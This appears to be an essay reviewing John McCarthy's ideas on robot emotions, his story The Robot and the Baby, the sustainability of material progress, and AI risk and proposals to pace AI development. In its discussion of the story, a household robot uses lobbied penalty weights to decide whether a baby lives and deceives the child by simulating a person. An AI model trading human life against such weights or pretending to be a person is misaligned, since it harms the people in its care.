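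Penrose objected that no computer could do what a mind does. He argued that understanding natural minds and building artificial ones would both take new physics, and part of his case came from Gödel. Whatever formal system a robot uses for arithmetic, a person can construct a sentence that is true if the system is sound but that the robot cannot prove in it. McCarthy replied that a program can also construct the sentence, so the robot can add it and get a stronger system. Both the person and the robot can repeat this through an infinite series of systems and beyond. McCarthy found it implausible that human thought in general depended on such remote technicalities. He also noticed that Penrose himself reasoned about theories as objects and preferred simple explanations, a form of nonmonotonic reasoning, but never let the machine do either.

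### The case against robot emotions

In the 1995 paper, McCarthy says that giving a robot emotions somewhat like ours would take a special effort. He is answering some researchers who had argued that a sufficiently intelligent robot would have them automatically.

McCarthy's argument starts from the idea that people reason mainly with what is in consciousness at the time. Because so much reasoning is nonmonotonic, a person may reach a conclusion that one further thought would have blocked. Emotions affect which thoughts enter consciousness. Anger, for instance, brings up ideas about its target and ways of attacking it. McCarthy thought that chemicals in the brain let in whole classes of ideas. A paranoid man's blood chemistry cannot contain a theory about the CIA, but it can let in ideas about threats, which are stored elsewhere. This is why the theory can disappear when he takes his medicine.

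McCarthy considered this a suitable mechanism for lower animals, from which humans inherited it. A programmer could imitate it by using a number to represent the level of fear and letting that number control which sentences entered the robot's consciousness. But he saw no reason to want a robot that panics. If a robot ought to react against harmful people, he thought its designers should make that one of its goals and rank it against the others. He also wanted to leave out the human tendency to keep pursuing a subgoal after it has served its purpose. For example, a child may learn ideas of good and bad to please its parents, then hold them for their own sake.

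His last reason was social. If robots were visibly sad, bored or angry, people would react to them as persons, "starting with children," and robots would probably acquire some status in society. He thought human society was "complicated enough already." He had held this view since at least July 1983, when he asked in a draft of the *Psychology Today* article, then called *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, who would want "a bunch of whining robots that have to be jailed." By August he had dropped that line and asked instead who would want an automatic teller that falls in love. He did allow some exceptions. In 2004 he thought it would be useful to give robots something we could call hopes, though he was warier about fears.

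The claim about special effort has not held up well, at least for outward signs of emotion. Language models learn from human writing, so they readily talk as if they were sad or angry, and it takes extra training to make them stop. This does not show that they feel anything, but McCarthy's social argument still applies to them because it depends only on how people react.

### The robot's sum

In *The Robot and the Baby*, McCarthy turns the social argument into law. The not-a-person principle, "first proposed in 1995," bars household robots from looking or acting like persons, because children might grow attached to them and later campaign for robots' rights. This is almost certainly a reference to McCarthy's own 1995 paper, which the story doesn't name but which gives the same reasoning.

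McCarthy's R781, one of 11 million household robots, looks like a giant metal spider and has a slightly repellent voice. It does not speak to children under eight, and parts fall off if someone kicks it, which relieves people's feelings. In *Robots are not just tools*, the roboticist Tony Prescott questions the assumption that people will see robots as tools if designers are transparent about what they are. McCarthy seems to have shared this doubt, since he went beyond transparency and made his robot unpleasant.

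The robot R781 works for Eliza Rambo, who is addicted to alcohol and crack and neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. Travis won't eat, and an online pediatrics text says he will die without human love. When R781 tells Eliza this, she orders it to love him itself. A robot cannot love, so R781 doesn't take the order literally and considers simulating love. If that works, Travis will believe that R781 loves him and is therefore a person, an outcome the rules penalize.

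McCarthy prints part of R781's reasoning, with a number for each outcome. Simulating love scores 0.902, the penalty for appearing to be a person is 0.900, and R781 acts on the difference of 0.002. Only the first result in the table below is McCarthy's; the others come from subtracting his figures. They assume the baby's life has a value of 0.883, because the robot scores the baby's death at −0.883.

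| Course of action | Value | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate love, as ordered | 0.902 | 0.900 | +0.002 |
| The same, with the penalty raised by 0.05 | 0.902 | 0.950 | −0.048 |
| Simulate love without the order | 0.883 | 0.900 | −0.017 |
| Inform the authorities | 0.883 | 1.020 | −0.137 |

Calling child welfare scores worst, though it is the obvious choice. Privacy advocates had lobbied for a penalty of 1.02 on telling the authorities anything about a robot's owner, so the robot counts a breach of privacy as worse than a baby's death. Saving Travis does not quite justify the pretense on its own. McCarthy doesn't show how R781 gets from 0.883 to 0.902, but the manufacturer, Robot Central, later says that only Eliza's order raised the value far enough.

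R781 covers itself with a blanket, gives itself a face like a Barbie doll's and talks in a woman's voice. Travis takes his bottle. Eliza throws them both out, the police surround them, and seven billion people watch online while a committee decides what to do. Robot Central warns that R781 will drop the baby "like a hot potato" once it calculates that he would survive without it. The 0.883 would then no longer count in favor of the pretense, but the penalty of 0.900 would remain. The robot's tenderness is a subgoal, and McCarthy had said that subgoals should not outlive their purpose. A human nurse's affection would probably have lasted beyond the emergency, so the human flaw would have been safer for the child here. The committee votes 10 to 5 to order R781 to go on caring for Travis.

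Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, reads McCarthy's story as the same kind of drama as Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, where robots also get into trouble when their rules conflict. But Asimov's laws come in a fixed order, with protecting humans first, whereas R781 has only weights, so a successful lobby can make something else count for more than a life.

Donahue also reads the story as defining love as the performance of loving actions, which is only partly right. R781 performs the actions very well, but the computer scientists on the committee still deny that it loves Travis, because it would have done the same for any other baby in his place. They would count it as love only if the robot were attached to him specifically. (Three other experts call robot love impossible, incoherent and obscene, in what looks like a parody of Dreyfus, Searle and Weizenbaum.) Donahue says that McCarthy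 never wrote about emotions in his scientific work, which overlooks the 1995 paper.

The anthology *Robot Uprisings* reprinted the story, and Publishers Weekly grouped it with the book's comic stories. The reviewer for the science fiction site SFcrowsnest thought little of the prose but found the dilemmas and public reaction it depicts worth reading.

### Asking a machine what to do

Eliza's lawyers sue, and a television network arranges a debate between R781 and an actress. She asks whether it would like to have wants of its own. R781 says no, because having no wants of its own includes not wanting to have any. Its only wants serve the goals people give it. A caller asks why it never thought about finding Travis a good family. R781 replies that it interprets metaphorical orders in the narrowest reasonable way.

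The head of Robot Central has to decide whether to settle the lawsuit. He follows what McCarthy calls a 1990s principle, which is to ask an AI system what would follow from each thing you might do, but never what to do. The system lists 43 possible actions, including asking the public whether to fight, and predicts that 82 percent would say yes. He likes this option and fights for a few weeks before settling for less than the original sum.

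The rule keeps the executive responsible for the choice and lets him weigh things the machine left out. But the machine still selects and describes the 43 actions, and he has no independent way to check the 82 percent. If he always took the option with the best forecast, the rule would make no difference.

The rule also applies only when a person is making the decision. In the story, robots do the housework unsupervised, while people vote on what should happen to Travis. But R781 was doing housework when it had to decide whether Travis would live, and it used weights that lobbyists had helped set long before.

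Five years after the incident, the government allows robots that care for children. The opponents are mostly right, as many children become more attached to their robot nannies than to their parents. The manufacturers make the nannies somewhat severe and program each one to be nicer when the parents are nicer, while still letting the parents win the contest for the child's affection. McCarthy writes that this "often worked."

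Many real AI companions have faces and human voices, which the not-a-person principle would forbid.

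## Whether material progress can last, and what threatens humanity

In *The Robot and the Baby*, McCarthy imagined laws that restrained a technology, but on the progress pages he mostly argued against restraint. He thought the whole world could reach and keep American living standards, even with 15 billion people, and that trying to limit progress was more dangerous than continuing it.

McCarthy's site quotes the historian Macaulay, who asked why people who see only improvement behind them expect something else ahead. The science writer Matt Ridley, who often quotes the passage, first read it there. McCarthy wanted a better reason for optimism than the past record. In *The Sustainability of Material Progress*, a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2006) wrote that no law of nature guarantees that humanity will prosper. He thought the economist William Stanley Jevons had good reasons in 1865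 to fear that England would run out of coal. McCarthy believed that only the development of nuclear energy made it possible to be confident that we won't run out of something essential.

### Energy for 15 billion people

An American uses roughly 300 gigajoules of energy a year, counting everything from gasoline to factory heat. Fifteen billion people living that way would use about 4,500 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), about seven times what the world uses now. The sun supplies the earth with about 10¹⁷ watts, according to physicist Tom Murphy's post *Elusive Entropy* on Do the Math. That comes to about 3 million exajoules a year. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the light they caught into electricity would need to catch about 0.7 percent of that sunlight to meet the demand.

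McCarthy preferred uranium as an energy source. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor converts the rest, uranium-238, into plutonium, which is also a fuel. According to his *Frequently Asked Questions About Nuclear Energy*, breeders get about 100 times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium, so even very expensive uranium is worth buying.

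The estimate of billions of years comes from *Breeder reactors* (1983), in which the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that breeders could supply all the world's energy at present costs for as long as the sun lasts. The uranium would come from seawater, and Cohen thought the supply could last so long because rivers keep carrying uranium from eroding rock into the sea. In *Long-term energy solutions*, he put the price of uranium from seawater at about $250 a pound. McCarthy calculated that uranium at $9 a pound cost 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At $250 a pound, it would cost about 1.1 cents in an ordinary reactor and a hundredth of a cent in a breeder.

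All of this depends on breeders, and there are still very few. *Uranium as an energy source* (Storm van Leeuwen and Pillet, 2023) concludes that worldwide use of fast reactors, the usual kind of breeder, is still not in sight. McCarthy's explanation was that ordinary uranium is so cheap that nobody needs breeders yet. That is plausible, but it also means nobody has shown that breeders can run at large scale at the costs Cohen assumed.

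Solar power has done far better than McCarthy expected. He thought the problem of storing energy would keep it much more expensive than nuclear power. But the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and in most places it is now well below the cost of new nuclear power, not counting storage. Cheaper solar power makes McCarthy's conclusion about energy stronger than it was in 2006.

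The "billions of years" figure also depends on energy use leveling off. If those 15 billion people increased their use by 2 percent a year, in about 330 years they would need all the sunlight that reaches the earth. The LessWrong post *Sustainability of Human Progress* makes the related point that McCarthy's calculations tacitly assume a civilization with much the same structure and needs as ours. McCarthy expected living standards to keep rising, so in the long run most of the improvement would have to come from something other than more energy.

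### Two sums, for trash and copper

McCarthy's slogan was "He who refuses to do arithmetic is doomed to talk nonsense." His landfill calculation is a good example of the method. The United States produced about 375 million tons of trash a year. If trash is as dense as water, a year's worth piled 10 meters high would cover 37.5 square kilometers, and a century's worth would fit in a square 61 kilometers on a side.

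The inputs are rough, but the conclusion can hold despite large errors in them. If the trash were half as dense, it would cover twice the area, which is still tiny for a country of more than 9 million square kilometers. The calculation covers only whether there is room for the trash, not what leaks out of a landfill or who has to live beside one.

The calculation about ores contains an error. McCarthy argued that we can't run out of metals, since using a metal doesn't destroy it, scrap piles will eventually serve as ores, and we could also extract metal from ordinary rock. Some people objected, citing the second law of thermodynamics. The geologist Preston Cloud argued in *Entropy, materials, and posterity* (1977) that the more dispersed a mineral is, the more energy it takes to collect.

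McCarthy agreed but said that the energy rises very slowly as the ore gets poorer. The minimum energy needed to separate one mole of a substance (a fixed number of atoms, 63.5 grams in the case of copper) from n moles of other material is RT ln n, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and ln the natural logarithm. At room temperature RT is about 2.5 kilojoules. Common rock contains about 25 parts of copper per million, so n is about 40,000 and its logarithm is 10.6. The minimum is then about 26 kilojoules per mole, or 0.42 megajoules per kilogram of copper. For an ore that is half a percent copper, 200 times richer than the rock, the minimum is 0.21 megajoules per kilogram, half as much.

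McCarthy added that, by this formula, extracting a single atom of uranium from the entire earth would take less energy than the atom could provide. He was right. The earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the minimum energy needed to extract the uranium atom is about 3 electronvolts, and the atom releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits.

But besides separating atoms, a mine has to dig up, crush and process all the rock, including the part it throws away, so the energy needed per kilogram of metal rises roughly in proportion to the amount of rock. The chemist Ugo Bardi has estimated how much energy this takes in practice. Energy Skeptic's *Minerals & Energy from Ugo Bardi's "Extracted"* gives his figure for copper from today's ores, and the blog Bountiful Energy (2017) quotes his figure for copper from common rock.

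| Source of copper | Minimum by RT ln n, per kilogram | Bardi's practical estimate, per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Ore, about 1 part in 200 | 0.21 megajoules | 50 megajoules |
| Common rock, about 1 part in 40,000 | 0.42 megajoules | 400,000 megajoules |

For common rock, Bardi's estimate is about a million times the minimum. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost more than $5,000 per kilogram of copper, which has recently sold for around $10. Producing 15 million tons a year, the output Bardi assumed, would take about ten times as much energy as the world now uses. His method is crude because it assumes breaking the rock down completely, and a process that dissolved only the copper could need much less energy. Still, an increase of this size goes beyond McCarthy's reassurance that we can afford more expensive extraction because mining and similar industries are only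 4 percent of the American economy.

McCarthy conceded that real extraction takes more energy than the formula gives, but said the second law isn't the reason. Murphy, who stresses the limits to growth, agrees with him about the physics and says the obstacles are practical. But those obstacles alone are enough to support worries about ores, so McCarthy's calculation, like Lord Kelvin's, was correct but omitted the most important factor.

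He also carelessly wrote that American mines were extracting copper from ore only ten times as rich in copper as the earth's crust, when typical American ore was closer to a hundred times as rich.

The argument works much better for the most common metals. Aluminum makes up 7 percent of the crust and iron 5 percent. By Bardi's rule, extracting a kilogram of aluminum from common rock would take about 140 megajoules, similar to extracting it from ore today. Recycling copper, or replacing it with aluminum in uses such as power lines, is more likely than extracting it from granite.

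### Paul Ehrlich and the bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was the best-known opponent of this kind of optimism. He and McCarthy clashed on a panel in 1978 over thermodynamics and low-grade ores. McCarthy had criticized one of Ehrlich's books for arguing that thermodynamics requires plants to outweigh plant-eaters, and plant-eaters to outweigh flesh-eaters. Ehrlich attributed the passage to the physicist John Holdren. In a letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1978), McCarthy sent Holdren a counterexample, a python in a hen house. If the python eats its own weight in a year and chickens mature in seven or eight weeks, the python can weigh about 12 times as much as the chickens alive at any one time.

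Two years later Ehrlich, with Holdren and another colleague, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. They chose five metals, $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The prices fell and Ehrlich paid $576. McCarthy rounds this to $600 and offers the result as evidence that metals were getting cheaper.

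The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran it for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. He would have won easily from 2000 to 2010, when China's building boom drove prices up. Prices over a decade depend heavily on booms and recessions, so they are a poor measure of how much ore there is.

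Ehrlich's case is stronger for things that nobody buys and sells. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. They disagreed about what to measure as much as about what would happen. McCarthy sided with Simon, and his pages cover Ehrlich's strongest concerns least thoroughly. He wrote that the loss of "important or individually interesting" species was quite small, but he gave no calculation and admitted that his page on the subject had little on it yet.

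McCarthy was more accurate about hunger than Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The 2006 slides list 1.6 billion malnourished people in 1970, 800 million in 1996 and, with a question mark, 400 million in 2010. The actual decline was much slower. The United Nations counted about 673 million hungry people in 2024, though it has changed its methods.

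McCarthy also allowed for a population of 15 billion, well above the peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s projected by the UN in 2024. The slides put the peak earlier, by the middle of the century. He thought a sense of crowding would limit population before any shortage of materials did, but birth rates have fallen fast in many countries with plenty of space.

In a more recent argument over limits, Do the Math's *Two Murphys, Part 3* (2026), Tom Murphy debates Dave, who accepts that our society was built on stocks that are running low but thinks we are moving to inexhaustible flows. Tom questions whether they are inexhaustible. Sunlight is a flow, but the panels and wires that collect it contain metals, so the question of ores comes up again.

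### Global warming

McCarthy's worst mistake was about climate. On the main progress page, he called it "still controversial" whether carbon dioxide was warming the earth or recent warm years were a statistical fluctuation or an effect of the sun, and he recommended a paper called *Why Global Warming Would be Good for You*. In 2006 he still thought it best to wait and see how much warming there was and whether it was good or bad.

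This was a poor summary even then. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the UN, had judged that greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

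McCarthy could have caught the error with his own method. A standard formula from 1998 gives the extra heating from carbon dioxide, in watts per square meter, as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old. The concentration rose from about 280 parts per million in the eighteenth century to about 370 in 2000, which gives 1.5 watts. The sun's 11-year cycle changes the heating by only about 0.2 watts. This comparison makes carbon dioxide hard to dismiss, though it doesn't show how much the earth will warm.

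McCarthy seems to have relied on the judgment of scientists. A passage quoted in *Sustainability of Human Progress*, apparently his own, says that he was fairly neutral until 1999 and then became more skeptical because so many scientists were "refusing to be stampeded by the politicians."

The mistake matters for the rest of his case because McCarthy held that energy is a commodity like any other, and that we should use as much as is worth its price. The price of coal does not include the damage from warming, so people who go by price will burn too much. Warming doesn't show that progress must end, and he was right that nuclear power could replace much of the coal. He also suggested cooling the earth with fine particles in the upper atmosphere, or cutting down northern forests, putting the wood in swamps and replanting. The weak part of his position was to wait and see, because much of the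 carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for centuries.

### Automated chauffeurs and household robots

*What Futures Shall We Make?* is about what people might want from technology once they know that progress can last. McCarthy preferred to think of the future as opportunities rather than inevitabilities, and he doubted that the pace of change was speeding up. He named two people who thought it was. The computer scientist Bill Joy feared the consequences, and Ray Kurzweil welcomed them. Kurzweil said in *Partisan Review* (2002) that the rate of progress was doubling every ten years. At that pace, a century of progress at today's rate would take about 30 years.

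Sawyer and McCarthy (2002) replied to Kurzweil in *The Reality Club*. The journalist Forrest Sawyer thought that Kurzweil's talk of destiny was close to religious dogma. McCarthy argued that life had changed faster in the nineteenth century. At its start, crossing North America to the Pacific took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railroad. In 1815 armies fought the battle of New Orleans after the war was over, because the news had not arrived, and by 1870 there was a telegraph cable under the Atlantic. As a test, he proposed living for a month without the inventions of one century or the other, and said that giving up those of the twentieth would be less stressful.

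McCarthy's argument that progress slowed is a good one about daily life between 1945 and 2000. He pointed out that the microwave oven was the only new household appliance of that period to compare with the refrigerator or washing machine. He later added that he had left out the Internet and the Web, which he ranked with cars, radio and television. Other writers also concluded that progress had slowed. Hudson Institute's *You Are Not Destined to Live in Quiet Times* calls the case for stagnation strong, but says that the pandemic and the rise of AI have largely refuted it. McCarthy's argument gave no reason to expect the slow period to continue, and he said that no law of diminishing returns was involved.

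Two of his proposals have now partly come true. He thought the computer-controlled cars of his day were not ambitious enough, and that only a full automatic chauffeur would change people's lives. Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix without a human driver since 2020 and has expanded to several other American cities. Its cars work as automatic chauffeurs within their service areas, but few people own a car that can do the same everywhere.

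McCarthy expected household robots "eventually," and he expected people in low-wage countries to provide remote service before then. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, but a general servant like R781 is much harder to build. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it could not yet do. The two stages McCarthy described may therefore overlap.

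McCarthy was too pessimistic about battery-powered cars. In a note added to the main progress page in 2003, he wrote, "It doesn't look like batteries will make it for cars." He expected liquid hydrogen to replace gasoline, since he thought nothing else would give the same range without carbon dioxide. According to the International Energy Agency, people bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024, including plug-in hybrids, which was over a fifth of all new cars. Hydrogen cars remain rare, and most store hydrogen as a compressed gas rather than a liquid.

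McCarthy assumed very little new technology in his case for sustainability so that it would not depend on wishful thinking. This led him to underestimate how far mass production could lower the cost of batteries and solar power.

### The menaces, and AI

A slide headed "Menaces" in the 2006 lecture lists an asteroid, climate change, the Gulf Stream stopping, "a super disease," "super terrorism?" and nuclear war. McCarthy considered nuclear war the worst of these, but thought it had become much less likely since the Soviet Union collapsed. The slide doesn't mention AI. His progress pages linked to a web page on menaces, but it was not accessible in late 2026, so whether that page mentioned AI is unknown.

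Others were already putting AI on such lists. In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described machine intelligence and nanotechnology as sources of both opportunities and dangers, and listed nuclear holocaust among the older threats.

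McCarthy's known reply to Joy concerns the speed of change, not the danger. Among colleagues, Michael Dertouzos of MIT came closest to answering Joy directly. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he refuses to stop AI research over the possibility that machines will surpass us, and wants to wait for evidence that the dangers are real. McCarthy's general attitude was similar. In a letter about a book he was planning, McCarthy (1974) wrote that the main problem was inventing things that improve life, rather than finding and suppressing harmful inventions.

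In his reply to Kurzweil, McCarthy wrote that human-level AI would revolutionize society "in more complicated ways than anyone has yet worked out," but he said nothing about danger. He also thought that a program might improve itself, which is a large part of why others were worried. In *World Peace*, his answer to the question of what he was optimistic about, McCarthy (2007) admitted that something "bad and surprising" could happen and that humanity would be safer if it expanded beyond the earth, but he did not mention AI. His recommendation that robots have no wishes of their own would serve as a safeguard, though his reasons for it were mostly about how people would treat robots.

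### Is progress safer than stagnation?

On the main progress page, McCarthy agrees that it is better to be safe than sorry, but says that progress is much more likely to be safe than stagnation. He argues that limiting progress would cause deaths by keeping people poor, and would leave humanity less able to deal with the emergencies that are bound to come.

The argument is strong for dangers that exist whatever we invent. Only an advanced society could deflect an asteroid, which is why McCarthy suggested practicing. The argument also works for many diseases. But when the danger comes from technology itself, further progress can increase both the threat and our ability to respond, and which grows faster will differ from one technology to another.

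McCarthy thought nuclear breeder reactors were necessary, but he accepted that someone might divert plutonium from them to make bombs, and he agreed that safeguards were needed. His defense of progress in general is compatible with strict rules for a particular technology.

McCarthy said in the slides that he was glad there is no world government, because countries that make bad decisions can eventually copy those that do better. This is a good way to learn about farm policy or power stations, but it assumes that a mistake stays mostly within one country and leaves people able to correct it. Joy feared that a mistake with machines able to copy themselves would spread more widely and leave people unable to correct it.

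In 2026 people who build AI began asking for limits. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

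McCarthy's argument is weak against a delay of that length. Ninety days without a better model would keep few people poor. He wanted progress to give people the ability to handle emergencies, and the wait is meant to add to that ability by giving them time to find problems. His argument would be stronger if the delays added up, or if a government used its power to block training indefinitely, because medicines and other inventions would then come years late.

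David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, for instance because large companies can afford to comply and new competitors can't. McCarthy was also suspicious of regulation, and thought most health, safety and environmental rules had probably achieved very little for what they cost. But Sacks's charge is about who gains from the rules, so it could be true even if the danger is real. In that case, it would be a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write them.
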